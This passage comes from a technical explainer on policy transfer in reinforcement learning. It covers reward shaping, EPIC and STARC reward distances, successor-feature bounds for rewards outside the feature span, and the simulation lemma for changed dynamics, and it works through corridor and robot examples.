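| Dock to dock | 1 | −1 | 1 |

With shaping, a round trip from the yard earns 18 and then −20, which is worth −18 after discounting, so the total is zero. Going to the dock and staying is still optimal. The reward distance from the original is 20, so the bound on the loss is 400, but the true loss is zero.

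With only the bonus, the robot's best policy is to shuttle back and forth forever. Starting from the yard, this is worth about 95, compared with 27 for arriving and staying, but it earns nothing under the original reward. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known faults in reward design to additions of this kind. They also prove the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any addition that isn't a difference of potentials can lead to a worse policy.

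Scaling, offsets and shaping combine into one correction. Writing $r(s,a)$ for the expected reward of an action, define

$$\delta^{*} = \min_{c\geq 0,\;\Phi}\;\max_{s,a}\;\Big|\,r_i(s,a) - c\,r_j(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] + \Phi(s)\Big|.$$

The stored policy $j$ is optimal for the scaled and shaped reward, so its loss on task $i$ is at most $2\delta^{*}/(1-\gamma)$. GPI with exact values loses no more than that. With finitely many states and actions, finding $\delta^{*}$ is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve reliably. Setting it up requires knowing the dynamics, because it involves an expectation over the next state.

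The discussion so far concerns optimal policies, but a trained policy may not be optimal. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) reports that shaping bonuses with the same discounted objective gave very different results when agents with a limited view learned to navigate. A potential based on path length helped on a task where the agent trained without shaping couldn't find the opening in a lava barrier. The experiments used a single configuration of one learning algorithm, so they don't establish how common such differences are. But they are a reason to measure $\eta_j$ for a policy trained on a shaped reward instead of assuming it is small.

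### The same tasks in different features

Weight distance also depends on how one writes the features down. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, replace the features $\phi$ by $A\phi$ and replace the weights $w$ by $(A^{\top})^{-1}w$. Then

$$(A\phi)^{\top}(A^{\top})^{-1}w = \phi^{\top}w,$$

so every reward is what it was before. The tasks haven't changed, but the distances between them have.

In the corridor example, a new task with weights (1, 1.2) is 1.02 from the training task (0, 1) and 1.2 from (1, 0). Recording the second feature in units a tenth of the size makes its values ten times as large and its weights a tenth as large. The new task becomes (1, 0.12), and the training tasks become (1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The nearest training task is now (1, 0), at a distance of 0.12, and the angle to it drops from 50 degrees to 7. The theorem still holds because $\phi_{\max}$ rises from 1 to 10, but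 its bound increases from about 20 to 24. Measuring to the ray doesn't help, since lengths and angles both depend on the units.

Reward distance compares the rewards themselves, so it does not depend on which features are used to describe them. In both versions, the new task is at distance 1 from (0, 1) and 1.2 from (1, 0). Barreto and colleagues leave open how to define features so that tasks with nearby weights also have similar policies.

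### EPIC

Weights do not help when the new reward is given as a program or a neural network. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a way to compare rewards learned from human data without training a policy on each. The method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes differences in shaping and scale, then measures the difference that remains.

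To remove the shaping, choose a distribution over states and another over actions. Draw states $S$ and $S'$ and an action $A$ independently, and replace the reward $R$ by its canonical form

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

If someone raises the potential of $s'$, the first term goes up by $\gamma$ times the increase and the average of $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ goes down by the same amount. The potential of $s$ cancels against $R(s,A,S')$ in the same way, and the last average removes constants. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same canonical form. For the robot, with both states and both actions equally likely, the forms are:

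| Step | Original and shaped reward | Bonus only |
|---|---|---|
| Yard to yard | −0.225 | −5.175 |
| Yard to dock | 0.225 | 5.175 |
| Dock to yard | −0.725 | 3.325 |
| Dock to dock | 0.725 | −3.325 |

The next step is to draw transitions from a coverage distribution and calculate the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so this normalises and compares at once. The distance is

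$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2},$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The shaped reward is at distance 0 from the original and the bonus-only reward is at 0.80. Raw reward distance would put them in the wrong order, at 20 and 18.

Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the usual name in this literature for the loss. Let $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ be optimal for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $G_{R_A}$ be expected return under $R_A$. Then

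$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*) \;\leq\; \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The constant $K$ must be large enough that, at every time step, the probability of each transition under either policy is at most $K$ times its probability under the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution is uniform, $K$ need not exceed the number of states squared times the number of actions. The best coverage distribution resembles the occupancy of the two policies, which nobody knows before finding the policies.

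For the robot, uniform coverage gives $K = 8$. With $\|R_A\|_2$ taken as the root-mean-square reward, 0.5, the bound is 640 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.016, which means a correlation above 0.999.

EPIC's advantage is that it can be computed without knowing the dynamics. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that should prefer state A to B to C but has learned a reward that ranks them A, C, B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there and the mistake doesn't show. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state. A distance that covers currently impossible steps can reveal the mistake in advance.

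That coverage causes a problem when the reward is a trained network. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argue that computing EPIC's averages requires evaluating the network on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its output is inaccurate. Their alternative, DARD, uses the environment's dynamics to avoid many of these transitions, but they do not prove a regret bound for it.

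### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances for fixed, known dynamics. When the dynamics are fixed, only the expected reward of each state and action matters. Two rewards that give each state and action the same expected reward, but divide it differently among the possible next states, are therefore equivalent, though EPIC does not remove this difference.

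A STARC metric first maps each reward linearly to a canonical form that is the same for two rewards exactly when they differ only by shaping and by this redistribution over next states. One such map takes any fixed policy $\pi$ and computes

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big] - V^{\pi}(s),$$

with $S'$ drawn from the true dynamics. This is the advantage of the action: how much better it is to take $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. For the robot and a policy that acts at random, the advantages are the same numbers as in the table above, because random actions there make both next states equally likely.

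The metric then divides each canonical form by its size $n(c(R))$, where $n$ can be any norm, and measures the distance between the results, for instance as the length of their difference or as the largest difference between their entries. This distance is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of $\pi$ under reward $R_1$. Every STARC metric $d$ has a constant $U$, fixed for the environment, such that whenever $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

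$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\leq\; U\,\big(\max_{\pi}J_1(\pi) - \min_{\pi}J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

The loss is thus measured as a share of the range between the best and the worst policy. Skalse and colleagues call a distance with this property sound. They also prove that STARC metrics are complete, which means that for some positive constant $L$, there is always a pair of policies that $R_2$ ranks in the same way and whose loss is at least $L$ times $d$ times the same range. Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors.

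Completeness doesn't mean that a stored policy will lose anything when the distance is positive. In the corridor example, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have the same optimal policy, so the loss is zero. The STARC distance between them is still positive because they rank other policies differently. Going right is worth more than shuttling between start and corridor on (1, 0.1), but not on (1, 0). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, an earlier paper with Skalse as first author, characterises the wider set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

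The theorem also gives no number for $U$. A step in its proof does give a usable formula when the comparison takes the largest difference:

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\leq\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\Big|\,c(R_1) - \tfrac{n(c(R_1))}{n(c(R_2))}\,c(R_2)\Big|.$$

This is a scaled and shaped reward distance with one choice of scale and potential. The linear programme for $\delta^{*}$ searches over all choices, so for a stored optimal policy its bound is never larger than the one from this distance.

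Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC's regret bound extends from optimal policies to any pair of policies that $R_2$ ranks as above, still with the factor $\|R_1\|_2$. They also prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment, and that the EPIC distance can be positive between two rewards that rank all policies identically under all dynamics.

The robot example shows how soundness fails. Two rewards can be tiny and exactly opposite on the steps that can happen, but give the same large reward for a step that cannot, such as choosing to stay in the yard and ending up at the dock. The canonical rewards are then almost perfectly correlated, so the EPIC distance is close to zero, yet the best policy for one reward is the worst for the other. EPIC's own bound still holds because $\|R_1\|_2$ includes the impossible step, which makes it huge compared with any return the robot can earn.

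### How well the distances track loss

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric above with the same kind of norm. The choice of norms also mattered, and with one combination the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052.

Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance from samples in a simulated two-jointed arm. A shaped copy of the true reward got an estimated distance of 0.90, although the correct value was 0. A random reward got 1.38 and the negated reward 1.71. The order was right, but a bound on the loss calculated from these estimates would be far too large. They attribute the excess to sampling noise, which can only increase a sum of absolute values.

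Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC distance predicted training success, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. More recent evidence for this is poor. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured the EPIC distance between a benchmark's reference reward and rewards revised over several rounds. The rank correlation between this distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of simulated robot tasks and +0.08 on another, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks. This counts against using EPIC to rank rewards that are all some way from the reference, but doesn't contradict the regret bound, which is vacuous except at very small distances.

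### Which distance to use

Someone who knows only the new task's weights and $\phi_{\max}$ can use the distance to each training ray. If the possible feature vectors are also known, the range of $r_i - c\,r_j$, minimised over $c$, gives a bound that is never larger and doesn't depend on the features' units. If the dynamics are known too, and there are few enough states to list, $\delta^{*}$ is preferable because it also removes shaping. All these bounds are valid, so the smallest can be used.

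When the new reward is a black box and the environment can be sampled but is too large to list, an estimated STARC distance is a reasonable way to rank the training tasks by similarity to the new one. To guarantee a limit on the loss, the estimate also needs a constant and a limit on the sampling error. EPIC suits cases where the dynamics are unknown or may change after the comparison. Its bound holds if the coverage distribution includes every step the two optimal policies might take, but a distance of 0.1 will usually be too large to guarantee anything.

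## When the new reward cannot be built from the trained features

Suppose the corridor example now includes a toll of 3 for entering the corridor. Both features are zero on that step, so no choice of weights can express the toll, and the stored successor features cannot account for it. The agent can still act as if it faced some task inside the family, calculating the stored policies' values for that task and applying GPI to them. Its loss then also depends on how much that task's reward differs from the true one.

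### The fitted task

Write $r$ for the new reward and $r_i$ for the reward of the task the agent uses in its calculations, the fitted task. In 2018, Barreto and colleagues extended their guarantee to this situation. As before, the library holds an optimal policy for each training task $j$, and the estimates of those policies' values on the fitted task are all within $\epsilon$ of the truth. Their Proposition 1 states that the GPI policy $\pi$ then satisfies

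$$\|Q^* - Q^{\pi}\|_{\infty} \;\leq\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\|r-r_i\|_{\infty} + \min_j\|r_i-r_j\|_{\infty} + \epsilon\Big),$$

where $Q^*$ and $Q^{\pi}$ are values under the new reward, and $\|\cdot\|_{\infty}$ is the largest absolute value over all states and actions. With the best-fitting weights, the first term is the size of the residual. The second is the reward distance from the fitted task to the nearest training task. If the new reward lies in the span of the features, the agent can set $r_i = r$, and the first term vanishes.

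The proof passes through the fitted task on the way from the best policy to the one in use:

$$Q^* - Q^{\pi} = \big(Q^* - Q_i^{\pi_i^*}\big) + \big(Q_i^{\pi_i^*} - Q_i^{\pi}\big) + \big(Q_i^{\pi} - Q^{\pi}\big).$$

The first bracket is the difference between the optimal values under two rewards, and the last is the difference between one policy's values under the same two rewards. By the two lemmas on reward change, each of these differences is at most $\|r-r_i\|_{\infty}/(1-\gamma)$. The middle bracket is the loss of GPI on the fitted task, which the earlier theorem bounds. Adding the three bounds gives the proposition.

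The fitted task exists only in the agent's calculations, but a different choice of $r_i$ can produce a different policy. Although the proposition allows any $r_i$, it must be a weighted sum of the features for successor features to supply the values that GPI needs.

Di Ventura and colleagues restate the result with weight distance in the second term. Their printed version multiplies the value error by 1 instead of $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is too small. Suppose an agent in a single state chooses between an action with reward 0 and one with reward −0.2, and errors of 0.1 make the two estimated values equal. The agent may then take the worse action at every step, which with $\gamma = 0.9$ loses 2, twenty times the error.

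### A toll in the corridor

We can add a third policy to the corridor library, the optimal one for $w = (1,1)$, which goes up and then forward. The new task has the same weights plus the toll. The toll falls on a step whose features are zero, so changing the weights cannot reduce the error there. The best-fitting weights are therefore still $(1,1)$, and the residual is 3. The fitted task is a training task, so with exact values the bound is $20 \times 3 = 60$.

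GPI assigns a value of 12.6 to "up" and 10 to "left", so it goes up, incurs the toll and ends with 9.6. Going left would have earned 10. The loss of 0.4 is the sum of the three brackets in the proof: $10 - 12.6 = -2.6$, $0$ and $12.6 - 9.6 = 3$. The proposition bounds the first and last brackets by 30 each.

Rewards on this task run from −3 to 1.4, so no policy can lose more than $4.4/0.1 = 44$, and a bound of 60 is vacuous. The worst policy, which moves back and forth between the corridor and the start forever, loses only about 28. Allowing for a constant offset, as in the previous section, halves the bound to 30, because the difference between the true and the fitted reward has a range of 3.

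### Counting the residual where it occurs

The figure of 60 comes from charging the residual at every step forever, although the agent pays the toll once. A finer bound weights the residual by occupancy. Let $e = r - r_i$ be the error of the fit, and let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the occupancy of $\pi$ from the start state. A policy's value is the sum of occupancy times reward, so the loss relative to the new task's optimal policy $\pi^*$ is

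$$\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi^*}-d^{\pi}\big)\,r \;=\; \sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi^*}-d^{\pi}\big)\,r_i + \sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi^*}-d^{\pi}\big)\,e.$$

The first sum on the right is at most $L_i$, the loss of $\pi$ on the fitted task, because $\pi^*$ cannot do better there than the fitted task's own optimal policy. The second sum contains $d^{\pi^*}$, which nobody knows without solving the new task. But the occupancies of any policy add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\pi^*$ can gain at most $e_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ from the error, where $e_{\max}$ is its highest value. Hence

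$$\text{loss} \;\leq\; L_i + \frac{e_{\max}}{1-\gamma} - \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,e(s,a).$$

In the toll example, $e$ is −3 on one step and 0 everywhere else, so $e_{\max}$ is 0. The agent behaves optimally on the fitted task, so $L_i$ is 0 too. It enters the corridor once, at the first step, so the bound is 3.

One can compute the last sum without any learning by running the policy on the new task and adding up the discounted differences between each reward received and the fitted reward. A value for $e_{\max}$ is harder to get because it has to hold even in states the agent never visits.

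Unrecorded bonuses are therefore worse for this bound than unrecorded charges. If entering the corridor added 3 to the reward instead of subtracting 3, the bound would be $30 - 3 = 27$. The agent would still go up and forward, for a return of 15.6, while the best policy would shuttle in and out of the corridor for 15.8. The loss would be only 0.2, but with a bonus of 10 the same behaviour would lose 30. The agent's returns reflect a charge on its route, but not a bonus that it could have collected many times or somewhere else.

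Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, use nearly the same argument, but take the largest error outside the sum. For a policy that is exactly optimal for the fitted reward, they prove

$$\text{loss} \;\leq\; \|\Delta M\|_1\,\|\Delta r\|_{\infty}.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the error of the fit, and $\|\Delta M\|_1$ is the total difference between the two policies' discounted visits to each state, measured from the start that makes it largest. Each policy's visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the difference is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, and the theorem is never weaker than the residual term of Proposition 1. The bound is zero whenever the two policies visit the same states, however wrong the fitted reward is. In the toll example, the theorem gives no improvement. The best policy spends all 10 of its discounted visits in the left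 loop, while the agent spends 1 in the corridor and 9 in the forward loop. The difference is therefore 20, its maximum, and the bound is again 60. The theorem doesn't account for where the error falls, because it multiplies two totals.

### The 2018 navigation experiment

Barreto and colleagues tested transfer to rewards outside the span in a simulated room with five objects of each of four types (televisions, balls, hats and balloons). The agent sees only an 84-by-84-pixel image from its own position. It picks up any object it touches, and another of the same type then appears at a random place. An episode lasts a minute. Each task is defined by four numbers, one reward per type, so in the task (1, −1, 0, 0) the agent should collect the first type and avoid the second.

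The agent trained on four base tasks, each with a reward of 1 for one type and nothing for the others. It was not given features, so it learned to predict the base tasks' rewards and used those predictions as features. In principle, this loses nothing if the base tasks' weight vectors span the whole space, because any reward that is a weighted sum of the original features is then also a weighted sum of the base rewards. The successor features are then the ordinary values of each stored policy on each base task. The agent can learn them from the actual rewards, so errors in the predicted features don't accumulate in them.

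The nine test tasks had positive rewards, negative rewards or both. The agent learned only four weights for each task and performed well almost at once, while agents using ordinary reinforcement learning needed many millions of steps. On some tasks those agents eventually matched or outperformed it. Learning an extra policy for the test task added virtually nothing when all the rewards were positive, but it did help on tasks with negative rewards. So the four stored policies did not always give the best achievable performance, even on tasks that the features could represent.

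To test rewards outside the span of the trained ones, Barreto and colleagues replaced the base tasks with 1000, 0100, 0011 and 1100. The last is the sum of the first two, and each task gives the third and fourth types the same reward. On several tasks where those two types have different rewards, the new set hindered transfer in some cases but generally had no strong effect. They call this a "smooth degradation" in accordance with Proposition 1.

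The proposition guarantees much less than that. If the third and fourth types are worth $c$ and $d$, the closest fit gives both the value $(c+d)/2$. The residual is then $|c-d|/2$, so the residual term of the bound is $|c-d|/(1-\gamma)$. When $c$ and $d$ are the highest and lowest rewards in the task, this term alone is as large as the limit on any policy's loss. The proposition is therefore consistent with the good results, but it would also have been consistent with complete failure.

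The evidence for "smooth" also comes from comparing only two sets of base tasks, without a series of increasing residuals. The second set has no policy for collecting the third type alone, so it changes the library as well as the features, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the residual from that of poorer policies. The plots show reward per episode. Measuring the loss would require the optimal policy, which nobody has for this room.

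The proposition also does not imply that losses change smoothly. Suppose the corridor has the same toll and three stored policies, but the weights are $(1, y)$. At $y = 0.58$, GPI goes left, which is optimal. At $y = 0.60$, it assigns "up" a value of 10.08, goes up, and ends with 7.08 instead of 10. The residual is 3 in both cases, but the loss jumps from 0 to 2.92.

One environment can show that a wrong fit to the new reward need not ruin a policy. In this environment, the agent can recover from picking up the wrong object because objects reappear and it can go on to the next one, whereas in the corridor, an agent that wrongly turns into a loop stays there forever.

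### Choosing the fitted task

Since Proposition 1 holds for any fitted task, one might choose the task that makes its bound smallest. That turns out to be poor advice. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|r-r_i\|_{\infty} + \|r_i-r_j\|_{\infty} \;\geq\; \|r-r_j\|_{\infty},$$

so, with exact values, no fitted task gives a smaller bound than simply using the nearest training task in its place. Take weights (1, 0.5) with the toll. The proper fit, (1, 0.5), has a residual of 3 and lies at reward distance 0.5 from the nearest training task, for a bound of 70. Using (1, 0) or (1, 1) instead gives 60. With (1, 0.5) or (1, 0) the agent goes left and loses nothing. With (1, 1) it goes up and loses 3.55.

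Agents usually fit the weights by least squares, the standard method for behavioural foundation models. These networks are trained on recorded behaviour, without rewards, to hold a policy for every weight vector. Tu and colleagues typically fit the weights to the rewards of 10,000 sampled states. A bound by Di Ventura and colleagues for such models includes the residual and the error in the learned successor features, but not the distance to the nearest training task, because the network has a policy for the fitted weights themselves.

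Least squares minimises the average squared error over the sample, whereas the bound in Proposition 1 depends on the largest error in any state. Suppose a feature marks a block of 100 states, where one goal state has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. If every state is equally common in the sample, least squares gives the whole block a reward of 0.01, and the largest error is 0.99. A fit that minimises the largest error gives the block a reward of 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Proposition 1 bounds the loss at 19.8 for the least-squares fit and 10 for the other. Yet if every state outside the block has a fitted reward of zero, the agent behaves the same under both fits, entering the block and staying there without looking for the goal, because the fitted rewards differ only in scale.

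With overlapping features, the choice of weights can matter a great deal. Tu and colleagues point out that when high-reward states are rare, the many low-reward states dominate the regression, and the fit may then give a low-reward state a higher reward than the goal. Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares weights and adjusts them to raise the fitted rewards of the high-reward states above those of all others, while keeping the fitted rewards close to the least-squares ones. The adjustment takes about a second and does not change the stored policies.

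On nine groups of navigation and manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, averaged over five kinds of learned features, success rose from 28.7% to 35.1%. When the agents observed the state directly, the gains ranged from 2.5 to 12.7 percentage points depending on the kind of features, but with images as input one kind gained only 0.1 points. Some individual results got worse. For a simulated humanoid with dense rewards, the average score relative to an expert rose from 0.496 to 0.648. A simpler formula that gives high-reward states far more weight than the others achieved most of that gain, scoring 0.613. BLS starting from those weights reached 0.700.

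Tu and colleagues also varied the number of features in one maze environment while keeping the number of reward samples fixed:

| Number of features | Success with least squares | Success with BLS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.9% | 84.7% |
| 50 | 74.3% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| 200 | 25.3% | 82.1% |
| 500 | 9.2% | 79.6% |
| 1000 | 22.0% | 82.7% |

For each number of features, both methods chose from the same trained policies, so good policies were available with 500 features, but least squares failed to select them.

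The theorem of Tu and colleagues does not prove that BLS reduces the loss. To connect the two, they conjecture that fitted rewards that rank the states correctly should lead to similar visits. This can fail in the corridor example without the toll. Weights (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.9) both give the forward loop the highest reward per step, followed by the left loop, the right loop and the corridor steps, but the best policy goes left in the first task and up in the second. BLS should also stay closer to least squares when rewards are dense than when they are sparse.

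A good fit doesn't help if the values calculated from it are wrong. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of an agent on making a simulated walker stand. The fitted rewards rose with the true return in all three. In the version that learned from images with no extra help, the estimated values followed the return only weakly, and the walker performed worse. That version's main problem was $\epsilon$ in Proposition 1, so a better reward fit would have helped little.

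### Which features to have

Giving the toll its own feature leaves the new task with weights (1, 1, −3) and no residual. Once the agent has learned how often each stored policy enters the corridor, GPI values "up" at 9.6 and goes left, with no loss. The bound is still 60, because the new task is now at distance 3 from the nearest training task.

Di Ventura and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a four-room grid world with 104 states, where each feature marked a block of neighbouring states. As they made the blocks smaller, the residual shrank and then vanished. But the same number of stored policies had to cover a larger space of weights, so the error from a missing policy grew and the total stayed about the same. More features help only if the library has policies suited to them, because a set of base tasks can span every reward and still supply no useful behaviour.

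In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) asks which features to choose when future rewards are unknown. The analysis covers three kinds of random reward: independent noise on every state and action, a single randomly placed goal, and a random number of scattered rewards with random sizes and signs. The agent starts from a reference policy, such as the one that collected its data, and is penalized for departing from it. It fits the new reward by least squares, computes the reference policy's values for the fitted reward, and shifts towards actions with higher values.

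Ollivier first proves that the Bellman gap, a common measure of error in value estimates, can fail to identify the better of two feature sets. The gap is the difference between the estimated value of an action and the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For the values in this setting, it equals the error of the reward fit. Under the first two reward models, the average squared gap is the same for any two sets with the same number of independent features, even though the sets may lead to different returns.

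The advantage of each action over the reference policy does separate them. The best features are the reward functions that produce the largest advantages for their size, and they are the same for all three reward models. A feature that is constant everywhere is useless by this measure because it gives no action an advantage.

In a deterministic environment with a discount factor close to 1, the best features vary slowly across the environment and record which distant regions are more rewarding. In symbols, they are the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues of

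$$\Delta^{-1} + (\Delta^{-1})^{*}, \qquad \Delta = I - P,$$

where $P$ holds the transition probabilities under the reference policy and the star marks the adjoint, which corresponds to running time backwards. (The inverse exists once constant functions are set aside.) With a discount factor of 0, only the next reward counts, and the best features record fine differences between actions in the same state.

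A popular choice, the Laplacian eigenfunctions, keeps the eigenfunctions of $\Delta + \Delta^{*}$ with the smallest eigenvalues. The two methods agree if every transition can be undone with matching probability. This never holds when the state includes speed, because a moving body cannot reverse its velocity in one step. Ollivier considers the two methods close enough that the theory may explain why Laplacian features did well in earlier comparisons.

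These results hold to a good approximation only when the penalty keeps the agent near its reference policy, and Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the features. The results also concern average return over rewards with no structure, so they don't guarantee performance on any particular reward. A designer who expects the reward to depend on tolls should include a feature that records them, even if the eigenfunctions do not.

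## When the environment's dynamics change as well

Suppose each step inside the left loop in the corridor example still yields the features (1, 0), but now moves the agent to the right loop with probability $q$. The new task has the same weights as one of the training tasks, (1, 0), so the weight distance is zero and there is no residual. But when $q$ is 0.1, going left is worth 5.74 instead of 10, while going up and then forward is still worth 6.3. The stored policy still goes left, so it loses 0.56.

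The stored successor features still give "left" a value of 10, because they describe the loop as it was before the leak. A guarantee for this case needs a measure of how much the dynamics have changed.

### The simulation lemma

Take two environments with the same rewards $r(s,a)$, all between −1 and 1, and with next-state probabilities $p$ and $p'$. Let $\kappa$ be the largest total absolute difference between the two distributions:

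$$\kappa = \max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}|p(s'|s,a)-p'(s'|s,a)|.$$

If a probability of 0.005 moves from one next state to another, the first state's probability falls by 0.005 and the second's rises by 0.005, so $\kappa$ is 0.01. The leak moves a probability of 0.1, so $\kappa$ is 0.2 in that case. $\kappa$ can be at most 2.

Run one policy in both environments, and call its values $V$ and $V'$. The reward for the current step is the same in both, so the difference comes from what follows:

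$$V(s)-V'(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(V(s')-V'(s')\big)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(p(s')-p'(s')\big)V'(s').$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference in value at any state. The first sum contributes at most $\gamma\Delta$. No value is further from zero than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the second sum contributes at most $\gamma\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. Hence $\Delta \leq \gamma\Delta + \gamma\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, which rearranges to

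$$\Delta \;\leq\; \frac{\gamma\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh first proved in 2002. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the fact that a single wrong transition can affect all later rewards, and the other from the fact that a wrong transition can happen at any step. Errors in the reward can also happen at any step, but they don't affect later rewards, which is why *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes them as less severe than errors in the dynamics.

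With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, a policy's value changes by at most 0.9. The optimal value also changes by at most 0.9, by the same argument as for a change of reward. Reusing the old optimal policy therefore loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2} = 1.8.$$

Values run from −10 to 10, so the greatest possible loss is 20 and the bound is informative. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\kappa$, the bound is 198, close to the greatest possible loss of 200.

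Published versions of the lemma use different units. Lobel and Parr assume rewards between 0 and 1, which halves the bound. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026), a paper on adapting to new dynamics without practice, includes an extra factor of 2. This factor is correct if one measures the change by the amount of probability that moves, which is half of $\kappa$.

The derivation above is pessimistic about large changes. It lets a probability of $\kappa/2$ go astray at every step without asking how much has already gone astray. Lobel and Parr instead follow the overlap, the part of the probability that is the same in both environments. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\kappa/2$ of it, so at least $(1-\kappa/2)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. For rewards between −1 and 1, their bound becomes

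$$\Delta \;\leq\; 2\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\kappa/2)}\right).$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the sharper bound is 0.86, hardly less than the classic bound of 0.9. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\kappa$, it is 66 instead of 99, so the bound on the loss of a reused policy falls from 198 to 132. The classic bound on that loss becomes vacuous once $\kappa$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, and the sharper one at twice that value. These limits are 0.11 and 0.22 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

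In the worst case that Lobel and Parr construct, a rewarding state leaks into a worthless one, much like the left loop. With $q = 0.1$ and rewards allowed to range from 0 to 1, the classic bound on the loss is 18 and the sharper one is 9.5. The greatest possible loss is 10, and the true loss is 0.56. Small changes in the dynamics, like small changes in reward, can leave the loss at zero, since the stored policy remains optimal until $q$ passes about 0.078.

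*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a version of the lemma that weights the error at each state and action by the policy's occupancy, so errors at states and actions the policy never visits add nothing to the bound. The paper cites Lobel and Parr as evidence that such bounds have the right dependence on error and horizon. This holds for small errors, where the classic lemma is the best possible linear bound, but Lobel and Parr also show that the classic lemma is loose for large errors.

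### Dynamics as a weighted sum

The simulation lemma applies to a single stored policy. To use GPI with a whole library, the agent also needs values under the new dynamics. Nikulski and colleagues get these by treating dynamics in the same way as rewards. They assume that

$$p(s'|s,a) = \chi(s,a,s')^{\top}u,$$

where $\chi$ is a list of known components and $u$ is a list of dynamics weights, none negative, that add up to 1. A slippery floor, for instance, can be a mixture of "the robot moves as intended" and "the robot slides to one side". Weights of (0.8, 0.2) describe a floor where it slides one time in five. The leaky corridor is a mixture of the old corridor and one in which the left loop always leaks, with weights (0.9, 0.1).

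For each stored policy $j$, the agent learns a matrix $\tau_j(s,a)$ of robust successor features, with a row for each dynamics component and a column for each reward feature. A row gives the successor features on the assumption that the first transition follows that component and all later ones follow the dynamics on which policy $j$ trained. The estimated value on a new task with reward weights $w_i$ and dynamics weights $u_i$ is

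$$\tilde{Q}_i^{\pi_j}(s,a) = u_i^{\top}\,\tau_j(s,a)\,w_i.$$

This formula is linear in both sets of weights, but the true value is not linear in the dynamics weights. The chance of still being in the leaky loop after $t$ steps is $(1-q)^t$, and no weighted sum of two fixed numbers equals this for every $q$. The formula uses the new dynamics for the first transition and the old dynamics after that. For an agent inside the leaky loop, it gives $1 + 0.9\times 0.9\times 10 = 9.1$, while the true value is 5.26. At the start, its estimate for "left" is still 10, because the first transition, into the loop, has not changed.

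### The four terms of the guarantee

Nikulski and colleagues prove (their Theorem 1) that the loss of GPI with these estimates is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j\Big(\|w_i-w_j\|+\frac{\kappa_{ij}}{1-\gamma}\|w_j\|\Big)+\frac{\gamma\,\phi_{\max}\|w_i\|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_j\kappa_{ij}+\|w_i\|\,\rho\right).$$

Here $\kappa_{ij}$ is an upper limit on the total absolute difference between the dynamics of tasks $i$ and $j$. It equals the smaller of 2 and a constant times $\|u_i-u_j\|$.

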